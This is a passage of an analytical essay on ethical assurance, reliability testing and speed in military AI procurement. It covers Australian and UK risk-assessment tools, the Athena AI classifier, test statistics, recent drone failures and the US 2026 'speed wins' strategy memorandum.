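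The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is for larger programmes whose ethical risk exceeds a threshold that Devitt and colleagues do not specify. A contractor writes the plan, and the department uses it to monitor the contractor's work and prepare for its own legal review of the weapon. The contractor must state at which design milestones it will run legal and ethical tests, how it will supervise subcontractors, and how it will answer the five questions in the table above. This could be the strongest of the three tools, because a contractor that fails to deliver a required plan can be in breach of contract. In 2021 the tool was a draft that the department had not approved.

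The tools also help explain where the word "ensures" in the double claim comes from. In 2021, Devitt and colleagues wrote that documenting ethical risks "ensures developers identify, acknowledge and attempt to mitigate ethical risks" early in design. Devitt also co-wrote the 2022 article, in which Roberson and colleagues extended the promise to commanders and operators. Elsewhere in that article, they wrote only that the method "aims to ensure" that developers do these things. The weaker version is much easier to defend. A compulsory box on a form can make a developer write down a risk, but a commander who never sees the form may not know about it.

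Trusted Autonomous Systems followed these tools with a Responsible AI in Defence Toolkit in 2023. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022, later revised), a study of moral responsibility for civilian harm, uses the toolkit's questions to describe military AI systems. The questions include what the AI element does, where the military will use it, and how it fits into the wider system of control over operations.

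### Athena AI

Athena AI's software is a classifier, a program that sorts what it detects into categories. It looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury. When it finds one, it alerts the operator that attacking the person or object is forbidden, but the operator decides whether to attack.

The design follows the "minimally just" AI that Jason Scholz, one of Roberson's co-authors, had proposed with Jai Galliott. Such an AI only has to recognise what nobody may attack. It does not judge what would be acceptable to attack. Devitt and colleagues support the idea with cases of human error, such as the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. They also warn that an enemy might put protected symbols on military objects to deceive the software. An operator using such an aid must remember that the absence of an alert is not permission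 to attack.

The Athena AI team worked on ethics from the project's start in 2018, when it made "improved ethical decision making" a core measure of technical performance. The former military legal officer's scenarios, which involved difficult decisions made on limited intelligence, shaped the first version of the screen and the rules the software would have to apply. In workshops during 2019, the team and its outside experts discussed how AI might support the law and the rules of engagement, and how to express that in code. Those workshops produced the 70-page framework.

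The team also used the Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet from the Open Data Institute. Engineers, other staff and military personnel worked through questions such as what would happen if the data were biased or the system mislabelled something. They recorded the risks they found in an ethical risk matrix, along with the action each risk needed, who was responsible for it and when they would do it. At every milestone, and periodically in between, the team checked whether it had mitigated each risk, removed it by a design choice, or still needed to monitor it.

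Roberson and colleagues list several results. The team can trace each version of the software to its training data, settings and performance on footage not used in training. The operator can see the estimated probability of blast damage and the software's confidence in its labels. To reduce ethical risk, the team changed how it trained the AI, though the article does not describe the changes. Roberson and colleagues also call for operators and decision-makers to learn when to trust the software and when to cross-check it.

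### One row of a risk matrix

Suppose a team building a similar aid worries that its software will miss a surrender gesture in poor light. The Australian template has no column for the risk that remains after the team has acted, so this example adds one. It also rates the risk to the person surrendering rather than to the project.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Train and test the recognition of surrender |
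| Ethical issue | The software misses a gesture in poor light and the crew attacks someone who has surrendered |
| First rating | Critical |
| Actions and owners | Vision engineer adds low-light and thermal footage by March; interface designer adds a warning by April; commander requires a second observer from first use |
| Residual rating | Major |
| Status | Open; review recorded footage every month |

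The first rating comes from tests. The software misses 6 of 200 surrenders in daylight, or 3%, and 50 of 200 in poor light, or 25%. If nine in ten surrenders happen in daylight, the average miss rate is 5.2%, which looks acceptable but hides the much higher rate in poor light. Braun and colleagues similarly warn that a good overall balance of risk in self-driving cars can conceal unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions. The team should therefore give poor light its own rating.

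When the software misses a surrender gesture, the crew may still see it and prevent an attack. The software misses 25% of gestures in poor light, and crews in simulator trials overlook 40% of those, so both miss one surrender in ten in these conditions. The result could be the unlawful killing of someone who has surrendered, which is the gravest possible impact. The team therefore rates the risk critical.

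Three people then try to reduce the risk. The vision engineer's new footage lowers the miss rate in poor light to 16 in 200, or 8%. The interface designer replaces the silent screen with a warning that surrender detection is unreliable in this light, and crews now overlook only 25% of the missed gestures, so 2% of surrenders still go unnoticed. The commander requires a second observer before any attack on people in poor light. If that observer catches half of those, the figure falls to 1%. The harm would be as grave as before but is much less likely, so the team lowers the rating to major.

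With only 200 test clips, the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 5% and 13%. New footage helps only with the gestures somebody thought to film. Many classifiers turn their internal scores into confidence figures with a formula called softmax, which makes the figures for all the known categories add up to 100%. If a soldier waves a shirt, and the software scores the image 4 for "fighter", 1 for "civilian" and 0 for "surrendering", softmax gives 94% confidence in "fighter". The remaining 6% goes to the other two categories, and the result doesn't show that the software has never seen this gesture. Devitt and colleagues point out that developers need another method to estimate whether the model includes the right category. Without one, a confidence figure on the screen could make the crew more certain of a mistake.

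### Who approves the risk that remains

In Britain, the team would handle its residual rating under JSP 936. The Ministry of Defence requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project, and another whenever a material change in the project's scope or outputs might alter the risk. Staff combine impact and likelihood into one overall rating for each use of AI, and that rating determines who must approve the use.

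| Residual ethical risk | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that oversees requirements or the one that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The major organisation that runs the project, such as a service command, which may delegate the decision |

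The surrender aid, now rated major, goes to a department-wide committee. Its first rating would have sent it to the top of the ministry. One strength of the ministry's system is that a cheap project that would normally attract no senior attention can reach ministers on ethical grounds alone. The approval process also gives a team a reason to write its matrix honestly, since people outside the project will read it.

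It also gives the team a reason to rate the risk optimistically. The ministry defines residual risk as the severity of the risk if the controls are in place and working as intended. If the team claimed that the second observer would catch nine missed gestures in ten, it might lower the rating to moderate and obtain approval at a lower level. In the field, the controls will not always be in place or work as intended. If the thermal camera fails, the software again misses 25% of surrenders in poor light. If the commander also waives the second observer on a busy night, one surrender in sixteen goes unnoticed, about six times as many as the approving committee accepted.

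The ministry has some protection against optimistic ratings. Senior leaders must review the ethical risks with advice from suitably qualified people and keep evidence of their decisions. Uses of AI in "kinetic effects" (physical attacks) and novel or contentious uses merit special attention from the ministry's AI policy unit. An aid that warns against attacks might or might not count as a kinetic use, because it fires no weapon itself but affects whether someone else does. The November 2024 version of the directive leaves the detailed rating method to separate guidance, so outsiders cannot tell from it where a moderate rating ends and a major one begins.

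Even after a system is approved, staff must safely halt its development or deployment if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or the risk is catastrophic. They may continue only when they can manage the risk sufficiently.

Staff must also withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, so someone has to set a limit for the surrender aid and measure its performance against it. Suppose the committee allows the software to miss no more than 10% of surrenders in poor light. Analysts would have to review recorded footage to find the misses, because the soldier may be dead and the crew may not have noticed the gesture. If they found 60 surrenders in poor light and the software had missed 12, the miss rate would be 20% and staff would have to withdraw the system.

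If the attacks continued, switching off the software would make things worse, because crews would also lose the 48 correct warnings. A safe halt would have to restrict attacks in poor light too. That decision belongs to a commander, who may well object. The ministry accepts that ethical risks sometimes require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, and it requires the Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that staff identify and manage the risks of such trade-offs. If the officer lets the attacks continue without the software, the project has followed the halting rule but increased the danger to people surrendering.

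### Whether the methods change projects

These methods show how a team could find and reduce an ethical risk, but the Athena AI case does not show whether they lead teams to build different systems. The article by Roberson and colleagues has six authors. One is from the company, four are from Trusted Autonomous Systems, which worked with the company on the ethical and legal design, and the sixth is Rain Liivoja, a law professor who had spoken at the Canberra workshop. A reflective article by insiders is a legitimate kind of evidence, since they know things that outsiders do not. But these insiders had reasons to see the project as a success, and none of the six authors had a reason to look for failure.

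The article reports no field performance. Although "improved ethical decision making" was a core measure of performance, the article gives no score for it, before or after the ethical work. It announces independent tests by human factors scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Group, and research at the University of the Sunshine Coast on how to measure performance against military ethics doctrine. The results it lists are mostly documents, procedures and features of the screen. These are useful and show that the team did a good deal of work, but they are not evidence that an operator with Athena AI spares more people than an operator without it.

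The article has no comparison project either, so readers cannot tell what the team would have built without the ethical method. It might have built much the same thing, because Athena AI exists to help operators obey the law, and a sensible developer would have consulted military lawyers and studied surrender gestures simply to make the product work. That makes it an unusually easy test of the method. For a firm making a faster missile, ethical advice would conflict with commercial aims much sooner, and success with Athena AI is little evidence of what such a firm would do.

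The case is also not an independent test of the Australian method. The project began in 2018, a year before the workshop and about three years before the report. Roberson and colleagues say that some of the project's ethical methods became tools in the report, which also drew on lessons from the project. Because the case helped to shape the method, it will naturally fit it. A proper test would need a project with different people, preferably with managers who did not expect ethics to help them sell the product.

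A better study would follow several similar projects, some with the method and some without, and record every design decision that changed because of an ethical concern. It would also measure errors that affect people, such as failures to recognise a surrender. This would be difficult because defence projects are few, secret and unlike one another. A ministry could start more modestly by letting outsiders read a project's matrix at the beginning and the end, and check which risks the team had reduced by changing the system and which it had only relabelled.

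### The charge of façade

Criticisms of AI ethics can help explain how a project could complete every form and change nothing. In 2020 Thilo Hagendorff, a German ethicist, described how ethics can seem like an add-on that outsiders impose on technical people. The philosopher Luciano Floridi gave the name "ethics bluewashing" to misleading claims and superficial measures that make an organisation look more ethical than it is. Both problems are more likely when principles come without guidance on how to apply them. The Australian tools were an attempt to supply that guidance, but a project can also use them superficially to look more ethical than it is.

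*ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, turns the UK Ministry of Defence's five principles into questions about a drone that helps medics sort battlefield casualties, and adds principles from medical ethics. The project team marks each section "yes", "partial", "no" or "not applicable" in a short summary, and writes detailed answers as a record for later audit.

A project can clearly fail some entries on the checklist. An auditor could check whether medics can override the system, whether the drone has a mode for autonomous attack, and whether it puts a badly wounded civilian ahead of a less seriously wounded allied soldier, as the checklist requires. Other entries, such as the instruction for users to respect human dignity, are admirable but would be hard for any project to fail. A checklist made up mostly of such entries would deserve the critics' suspicion.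 Lee and colleagues present theirs as an unfinished guide for developers and invite comments, but they give no evidence of what it has changed.

The charge of being a façade is partly justified for the Australian matrix, whose own example counts "stakeholder buy-in" as an ethical outcome. It is less justified for JSP 936, under which a project with a bad rating can be referred to ministers and a system that behaves badly can be withdrawn from service. Even so, the ministry's covering note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" and allows teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. That is reasonable for new rules, but a team could remain on such a plan for years.

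Roberson and colleagues seem to recognise that voluntary tools are not enough, and conclude that responsible innovation in industry and defence will need mandates for ethical design and assurance, for instance in acquisition and testing. A mandate would at least reach firms that have no commercial reason to volunteer. But it would also lead more people to complete forms they do not believe in, so it would work only if someone with the power to refuse a system read those forms.

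A different response is to fit the assessment to the case. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain*, published in October 2025, rejects a one-size-fits-all standard and proposes the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework. MARC is meant to give assessors a structured way to work out what a general principle requires in a particular military setting. A policy brief by HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, explains that the setting has several dimensions besides the operational domain (land or sea, for example) and illustrates the framework with use cases.

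The surrender aid shows the appeal of varying the standard with the military context. A miss rate of 8% matters less on a foot patrol, where soldiers can shout and wait, than in an air strike, where nobody can call the bomb back. A single standard for both would be too strict for the patrol or too lax for the strike. The Australian checklist already starts with the military context, but it gives no guidance on how that context should change the rest of the assessment.

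Illustrations can show that people can apply MARC to different systems and that it draws their attention to relevant differences, but not that a team using it would build a safer or more humane system than a team using a plain checklist. Assessing each case on its own terms also makes projects harder to compare, and it lets a team that has failed to meet a general standard argue that its context is special.

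## What reliability means and whether ethical work secures it

A team that has completed its risk matrix and obtained its approvals still has to show that its system works. The first half of the double claim is that responsible innovation helps the team do this. Whether it does depends on what reliability means and how much evidence of it anyone can gather.

### Reliable, robust, secure and resilient

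The UK Ministry of Defence made reliability one of its ethical principles for AI, and JSP 936 defines its parts. A system is reliable if its behaviour achieves the intended outcomes within acceptable limits of performance, even if nobody can predict each output. It is robust if it responds appropriately to inputs its designers did not plan for. It is secure if it withstands accidental data loss and deliberate attack, and if its links to other systems do not weaken it. The other parts are resilience, the ability to manage a failure and recover from it, and maintainability, which is how easily engineers can correct and update the software.

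A system can have some of these qualities and lack others. The reconnaissance drone would be reliable in clear weather if it marked military vehicles correctly on nearly every clear day. It would not be robust if it went on marking vehicles with equal confidence in fog, which its designers had left out of the training footage. It would not be secure if an enemy could feed it a false position, or resilient if a failed camera left it circling until the battery ran out.

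Any claim of reliability applies to an operational design domain, the conditions for which developers designed and tested the system. The UK Ministry of Defence warns staff not to expect AI to be reliable outside its domain, and says that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour even inside it. Teams must therefore tell operators what the domain is and limit the system's behaviour, for instance by place, time or function. When the ministry buys a civilian robot, staff must also identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions its maker intended and those of military use, and test how far performance drops. For example, a delivery drone may navigate well by satellite over a suburb, but an army will want to fly it where satellite signals are jammed.

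If AI takes over a task from people or older software, a team may be able to use the existing performance target. The Ministry calls this standard "Globally At Least Equivalent". Software that plans vehicle routes, for example, should carry no greater risk of failure than the people who used to plan them. This is fair because it doesn't hold the software to a stricter standard than the planners. But the team needs to know how often the planners failed, which an army may never have recorded. Testers would also need about 6,700 trials each of the software and the planners to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 4% at the usual level of statistical significance.

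### How much testing a claim needs

A drone that completes all its trials without a failure may still have a true failure rate well above zero, because a system that fails occasionally will often get through a short series by luck. If the drone fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the highest value of p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is close to 3/n unless n is very small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

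| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

To support a claim that a system fails no more than 1% of the time, a team needs about 300 trials without a failure, or about 475 if one trial fails. Even that rate may be too high, since a drone that classifies 1,000 vehicles a day would get about ten of them wrong. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate requires ten times as many trials. A claim of 0.01% would need about 30,000, which would take more than eight years at ten trials a day.

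The rule works only if the trials are independent and representative. Three hundred flights over one field on one afternoon are not independent in any useful sense, because whatever makes the first succeed will probably make the rest succeed too. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that repeating the same test shows how much a system's behaviour varies, but not how it behaves in other conditions.

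Representative trials contain the same mix of conditions as real missions. The Department estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions can combine into "billions to trillions" of different situations. Testers could estimate average performance from a random sample of these, as pollsters do with voters, but nobody can draw a random sample from the battles of a future war. An average can also hide poor performance in rare conditions, as it did with surrenders in poor light. If one mission in a hundred takes place in snow, 300 representative trials will include about three in snow, and three trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate in snow as high as 63%.

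Simulation can provide thousands of trials. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon office that independently oversees operational testing, acknowledges that live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible, and calls for simulation that testers keep checking against physical trials. The checking is essential because, if a computer flew 30,000 missions without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator, and the rate in the air could be much higher.

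### Enemies, new terrain and updates

An enemy can make a good test result worthless by exploiting the rare situations in which a system fails, for example by disguising a school bus as a military transport. Suppose recognition software fails in one situation out of 10,000, and the enemy finds out which one and recreates it every time. The 1 in 10,000 figure then no longer predicts how often the software will fail. The Department of Defense cautions that an autonomous system may have no operator to give its information a "sanity check".

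Testers can include an opponent in their trials. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's commercial technology office, tested in Alaska whether small attack drones could navigate and hit targets while somebody tried to jam their signals. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* presented the trial as a lesson in the pitfalls of fielding American drones. Such trials are much better than flying in empty airspace, but they only show how a drone copes with jamming the testers thought of.

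Forces also use equipment in places and for tasks that its designers never considered. American crews learned to drop the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, on moving vehicles, and they could see whether the adaptation was working. An autonomous vehicle that had passed its tests on well-marked American roads might have to drive on the left in Britain or on tracks with no markings, and its test results would be weak evidence of how it would perform in either setting. This is why the UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to monitor whether a system in service is still inside its domain.

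A software update changes the system that testers evaluated. Retraining can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it acquires new ones, so the Ministry requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after each update. Some systems may even retrain themselves in service. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might make it avoid passable brown ground too. Test results for such a system are only a "snapshot". Old results can still be useful after an update, since a change to the map display probably doesn't affect the vision software, but someone has to show that it doesn't.

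Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how well such arguments hold for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and may remember earlier sessions. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions, all of which agents weaken. Two examples are that a system's behaviour is repeatable and that evidence about it stays current. An agent with a memory can change from one week to the next even if nobody updates it. Mistakes also carry over from step to step. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects an error, the agent completes the task correctly only 82% of the time.

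Richard and colleagues argue that a team can satisfy every testing requirement and still have no good reason to think that the system will behave in service as it did in the tests. They do not show that military agents fail often. The argument matters in practice because in June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a set of agents that will search intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing". Richard and colleagues think that claims narrower than "this agent is reliable" could be justified if test methods mature. A team would state how the agent performs on one kind of mission, within limits that other software enforces while the agent runs, and how much its results vary between runs. The team would also say when the evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

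### A warning that is usually wrong

A single failure rate can mislead even when the tests are good, because a classifier can be wrong in two ways. Suppose software like Athena AI observes 1,000 people, of whom 50 are protected from attack because they are medics, wounded or surrendering. It catches 95% of the protected people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. On average, the results look like this:

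| | Flagged as protected | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected people | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 142.5 | 857.5 | 1,000 |

The software misses two or three protected people. It raises about 142 alerts, and only a third of them are correct. Its overall accuracy of 90% is a nearly useless measure, because a program that never raised an alert would be 95% accurate and would miss all 50 protected people.

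The proportion of correct alerts also depends on where the army uses the software. Near a hospital, where perhaps 500 of the 1,000 people are protected, about 90% of the alerts would be right. In a trench line with only five protected people, about one alert in 22 would be right. The software and its error rates are the same in all three places. A crew that trained near the hospital would learn to trust the alerts, while a crew in the trenches might learn to ignore them. The 95% figure describes only the software, but protecting people also depends on the crew. Software and crew can fail together, as they did when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

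The example also shows how much data it takes to test for the errors that matter most. To support a claim that the software misses no more than 1% of protected people, testers need to run it on 300 protected people without a miss. If they film ordinary scenes in which one person in 20 is protected, they will have to record 6,000 people. Filming actors surrendering would require fewer recordings, but the test would be reliable only if the actors surrender as frightened soldiers do.

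### What tests in 2025 and 2026 found

The best-known failures of this period happened at sea. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the previous month. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second autonomous boat hit it at speed and vaulted over its deck. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention.

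A person with direct knowledge of both incidents attributed them to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. L3Harris told Reuters that it stood behind the safety of its product. In April the Navy's procurement unit had called a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats "a major step forward". If that demonstration counts as one trial, its success was compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%.

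Anduril drones also failed in the air. In November 2025 a US military aircraft released an Altius, a winged drone, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, a digest of another Reuters story, adds that a second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test soon afterwards. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* also mentions that an Anduril helicopter drone crashed during US Army training in Germany in January 2025.

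None of these reports shows how often the systems fail, because none gives the number of successful trials. A crash in a test does not by itself discredit a company, since testers are supposed to find failures before crews do, and a company whose drones never crash may be testing them too gently. A failure that recurs after the company claimed to have fixed it would be a better sign of trouble, but outsiders can seldom find out whether this has happened.

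Reports of success have the same weakness. In August 2026 HII, an American shipbuilder, announced that the Defense Innovation Unit had recognised the completion of its small drone boat project, after two boats went through sea tests that included "degraded-environment testing". MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) lists the kinds of test, but nobody can calculate an upper bound from that list. More boats are coming. Seven companies began sea trials of unmanned systems in the summer of 2026, according to CIMSEC's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). In October, Seck's *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (2026) reported the first deployment of a medium-sized drone boat.

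Official evaluations are more informative. American law requires DOT&E to establish whether weapons are ready for combat before mass production. According to the watchdog group POGO, before the office existed, troops received inadequately tested weapons, such as the M16 rifle, that failed in combat. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. It rated four of 11 systems operationally effective, meaning they could carry out their missions. It found only three of 13 suitable, a judgment that covers reliability, availability, safety and training.

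These figures cover weapons of every kind, most of them not autonomous. They look worse than those for the previous nine years, when 53% of systems were effective and 48% suitable, but the sample is too small to prove a decline. Three out of 13 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 54%. The figures do show that unreliability is common in new weapons and often persists until the last stage of testing.

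DOT&E also reports on individual drones, and two of them illustrate the assumptions behind the rule of three. The MQ-4C Triton is a large unmanned aircraft used to monitor the sea. The Navy declared it operational in July 2023 and has since fielded five further configurations without operational testing of their effectiveness or suitability. DOT&E says that any effects of these changes on how well the Triton gathers images and radar tracks "are not known". Its effectiveness at its main job, intercepting signals, is entirely unknown. DOT&E expects that an earlier configuration was not reliable enough to sustain the planned pace of flights.

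The Navy proposed to use data from a prototype that Boeing had flown between 2019 and 2021 to support a production decision on the MQ-25 Stingray, a carrier-based drone that will refuel other aircraft. DOT&E judged this inadequate because the prototype had a different internal structure, fuel system and communications from the aircraft the Navy was buying, and Boeing had flown it from a different ground station.

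Even large and costly tests produce small samples. In May 2025 the Navy fired 30 Mk 48 homing torpedoes in two exercises, 12 of them with newer software. If every torpedo had worked, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 10% for all 30 and 22% for the 12 with newer software. DOT&E never evaluated the results, because in July it removed the torpedo's operational testing from its oversight. FlightGlobal reports that a new radar-homing missile, the AARGM-ER, succeeded in one of three tests against simulated air defences. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 1% and 91%.

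The NGJ-MB, a jamming pod for crewed aircraft, shows that comparing a system's performance with its predecessor's can miss poor reliability. DOT&E found the new pod at least as effective as the old one against the threats on the test ranges, and sometimes better. But it also found the new pod unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because it was still too unreliable.

### From ethical work to reliability

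The UK Ministry of Defence tells its staff that putting its ethical principles into practice "will ultimately result in" more robust, reliable and effective AI. It does not argue for this at length, but its rules suggest that ethical work and reliability engineering consist largely of the same activities, so a team that does the ethical work will have done much of the engineering.

Data handling is one such activity. A team that worries about bias needs to know where its data came from and who is missing from them. The Ministry requires a record of the data's origin from collection onwards, and an engineer needs the same record to find out why the drone confuses irrigation pipes with rocket tubes. The Ministry also advises teams to make sure that the data are relevant to the system's domain, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance may mean including more examples of something rare, such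 as surrender, than would occur in the real world, so that the software learns to recognise it.

Realistic testing also serves both purposes. The Ministry requires tests throughout the domain and at its edges, and tests beyond it to check that the system behaves safely there. A lawyer or an aid worker will ask for these tests because people live in those conditions, and an engineer because the system may break in them. Failure analysis is similar. A team that asks who gets hurt if the camera fails will go on to study how the camera can fail, and then design the drone to fly home when it does.

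The US Department of Defense's guidebook offers some support for this overlap. It lists nine methods that can help testers with ethical problems, six of which also appear on its list for making tests adequate. These six include testing that combines live and simulated forces, continued testing after the system enters service, and software that monitors a running system and keeps it within safe limits.

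Ethics and reliability overlap, since Britain, Australia and the United States all count reliability among their ethical principles for military AI. But this overlap proves less than the Ministry promises. If ethical work includes making a system reliable, then completing that work secures reliability by definition, which doesn't show whether workshops, risk matrices and outside advisers help. The claim is informative only if it concerns those other parts of ethical work.

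Those parts can help if they lead a team to do useful work it would otherwise have skipped. An ethics adviser might be the first to ask how many farm trucks the drone marks by mistake. Engineers who already work under strict aviation safety standards would gain much less. The Department's guidebook lists methods, not results, so it cannot show which case is more common. The drone boat collision does not show this either. Thorough testing of how one company's software communicates with another's boat might have prevented it, but Reuters does not report what ethical work the companies had done.

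Many obstacles to good testing are also beyond an ethics adviser's control. When DOT&E found tests inadequate or only partly adequate, the reasons included fielding before operational testing, test articles that differed from the fielded system, too little data, and ranges that could not reproduce realistic conditions. DOT&E has also acknowledged gaps in the Pentagon's ability to test unmanned systems. Conscientious developers cannot make up for a missing test range or for a department that waives its testing rules.

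Ethical work probably has its greatest effect on what a team means by reliable. Suppose the developers of the classifier decide that missing 5% of protected people is intolerable. They lower the threshold for an alert until the software misses only 1%, and it then wrongly flags 25% of everyone else. In every 2,000 people, it now misses one protected person on average instead of five. But its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, and only about one alert in six is right. An engineer with an accuracy target would say that the ethics adviser had made the software less reliable, and the adviser would reply that the target was wrong. Testing can measure the errors each threshold produces, but it cannot settle whether the engineer or the adviser is right.

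### Reliable and wrong, ethical and broken

Suppose the drone's software recognises lorries correctly 999 times in 1,000, and a commander uses it to find and destroy lorries bringing food to a besieged town. The software would meet every performance target, and more accurate software would help the commander destroy more of the food. Reliability is therefore not sufficient for responsible use, though it is usually necessary, because an unreliable weapon is ethically unacceptable in most circumstances.

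Suppose instead that everyone acts carefully and in good faith: the developers consult widely, trace all their data, fill in every row of the matrix and run 300 clean trials, and the approving committee reads everything closely. The true failure rate could still be close to 1%, or about ten failures in the first 1,000 missions. There could be many more if the enemy has found a weakness or an update has introduced one.

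The Department of Defense describes a case in which commanders want an autonomous system for an operation that is about to begin. Sending it at once could save lives, but testers have not tried it in some of the conditions the commanders expect, and it has already behaved in unintended ways several times. The Department asks whether anyone can ethically use the system but does not answer, because it may be unclear how reliable the system is. It also admits that its five ethical principles for AI have no clear and established standards for testing. An ethicist could help the commanders decide how much risk of failure they may impose, and on whom. The commanders would still need more trials in the conditions they expect to find out how large that risk is.

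## Whether responsible innovation costs speed and military effectiveness

A system is militarily effective if it helps a force achieve its aims. Even reliable equipment can't do this if it arrives too late or goes unused. Suppose a reconnaissance drone works on 99% of its missions, but it reaches the army halfway through a year-long war, and crews find it so awkward that they fly it on only half the missions it suits. It contributes to about 25% of the year's suitable missions (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.99). A cruder drone works on only 90% of its missions, but it is available from the first day and crews use it on 80% of the missions it suits, so it contributes to 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

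The crude drone is nearly three times as effective if we count a failure only as a mission that achieved nothing. It fails on 8% of the possible missions, compared with 0.25% for the other drone. The army should buy the crude drone if a failed one merely drops into a field, but not if failure means that the software marks a farmer's pickup as a rocket launcher and a crew fires on it. People who argue about speed often have different kinds of failure in mind.

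### The British claim of military advantage

In its covering note to JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that people sometimes see ethics as a barrier to innovation, but says this "could not be further from the truth". It argues that teams who consider ethical effects early will foresee obstacles that might otherwise stop them, and that the resulting systems will advance "our military edge". It also expects NATO allies to work together more easily if they have confidence in one another's AI.

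The same covering note tells staff to improve the rules as they go, so that the rules do not "inadvertently handicap" essential research and development. This suggests that ethical work can sometimes be a barrier. In the directive itself, the Ministry accepts that some uses of AI cannot meet every requirement, and it lets teams adapt the rules if they assess and manage the extra risk. It also expects some trade-offs between ethical risk and operational effectiveness.

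These statements are compatible if ethical work improves British systems on average but delays or weakens some of them. Using a second observer for attacks in poor light, for example, will sometimes give an enemy fighter time to escape. That is a real military disadvantage, but the Ministry could argue that it is justified. The published directive does not supply the evidence needed for the covering note's stronger claim. The Ministry has case studies of good practice but has made them available only internally.

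Staff should also ask whether they need AI at all, since existing equipment will sometimes be the most effective choice. The Ministry wants them to compare the risks of AI with those of existing technology and, where a component's risk is major or worse, to record why they chose it.

### The American case for speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum built around the rule that "speed wins" (US Department of War, 2026). Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the side that learns faster will win. He says commercial models improve so quickly that a force should not be using one that is months old. He therefore wants small teams to compete, put software in operators' hands, collect feedback "within days not years" and issue updates faster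 than an enemy can adapt. He concludes that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

This is a serious argument. If an army tests a system for two years, the threat it was built to meet may no longer exist, and crews learn things in service that they cannot learn on a test range. But Hegseth gives no evidence about the size of either risk. His memorandum also covers both chatbots that draft emails and software that helps to select targets, and the balance of risks must differ between them.

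He wants the department to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Ten trials a day for 30 days gives 300 trials, which can show at best that a system fails no more than about 1% of the time. The deadline may be harmless for software that summarises documents, because evaluators can run thousands of automated tests on it overnight. They cannot test that quickly when each trial needs an aircraft, or an officer deciding whether to accept a model's advice. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, they also have to start the trials again four times a year.

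Hegseth orders staff to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation, among other things. He could mean that staff should remove whatever delays testing, or that testing is itself a blocker. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading.

Under Hegseth's memorandum, a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. American law requires operational testing before mass production, so the board cannot waive that. But Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, is not a statute. As the Department of Defense explained in 2023, the directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, unless it meets a specific exemption. Legal reviews of new American weapons are also required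 by policy, not statute. The memorandum's wording apparently allows the board to waive either kind of review, though Hegseth does not tell it to do so. The weapon's users would still have to obey the law of war.

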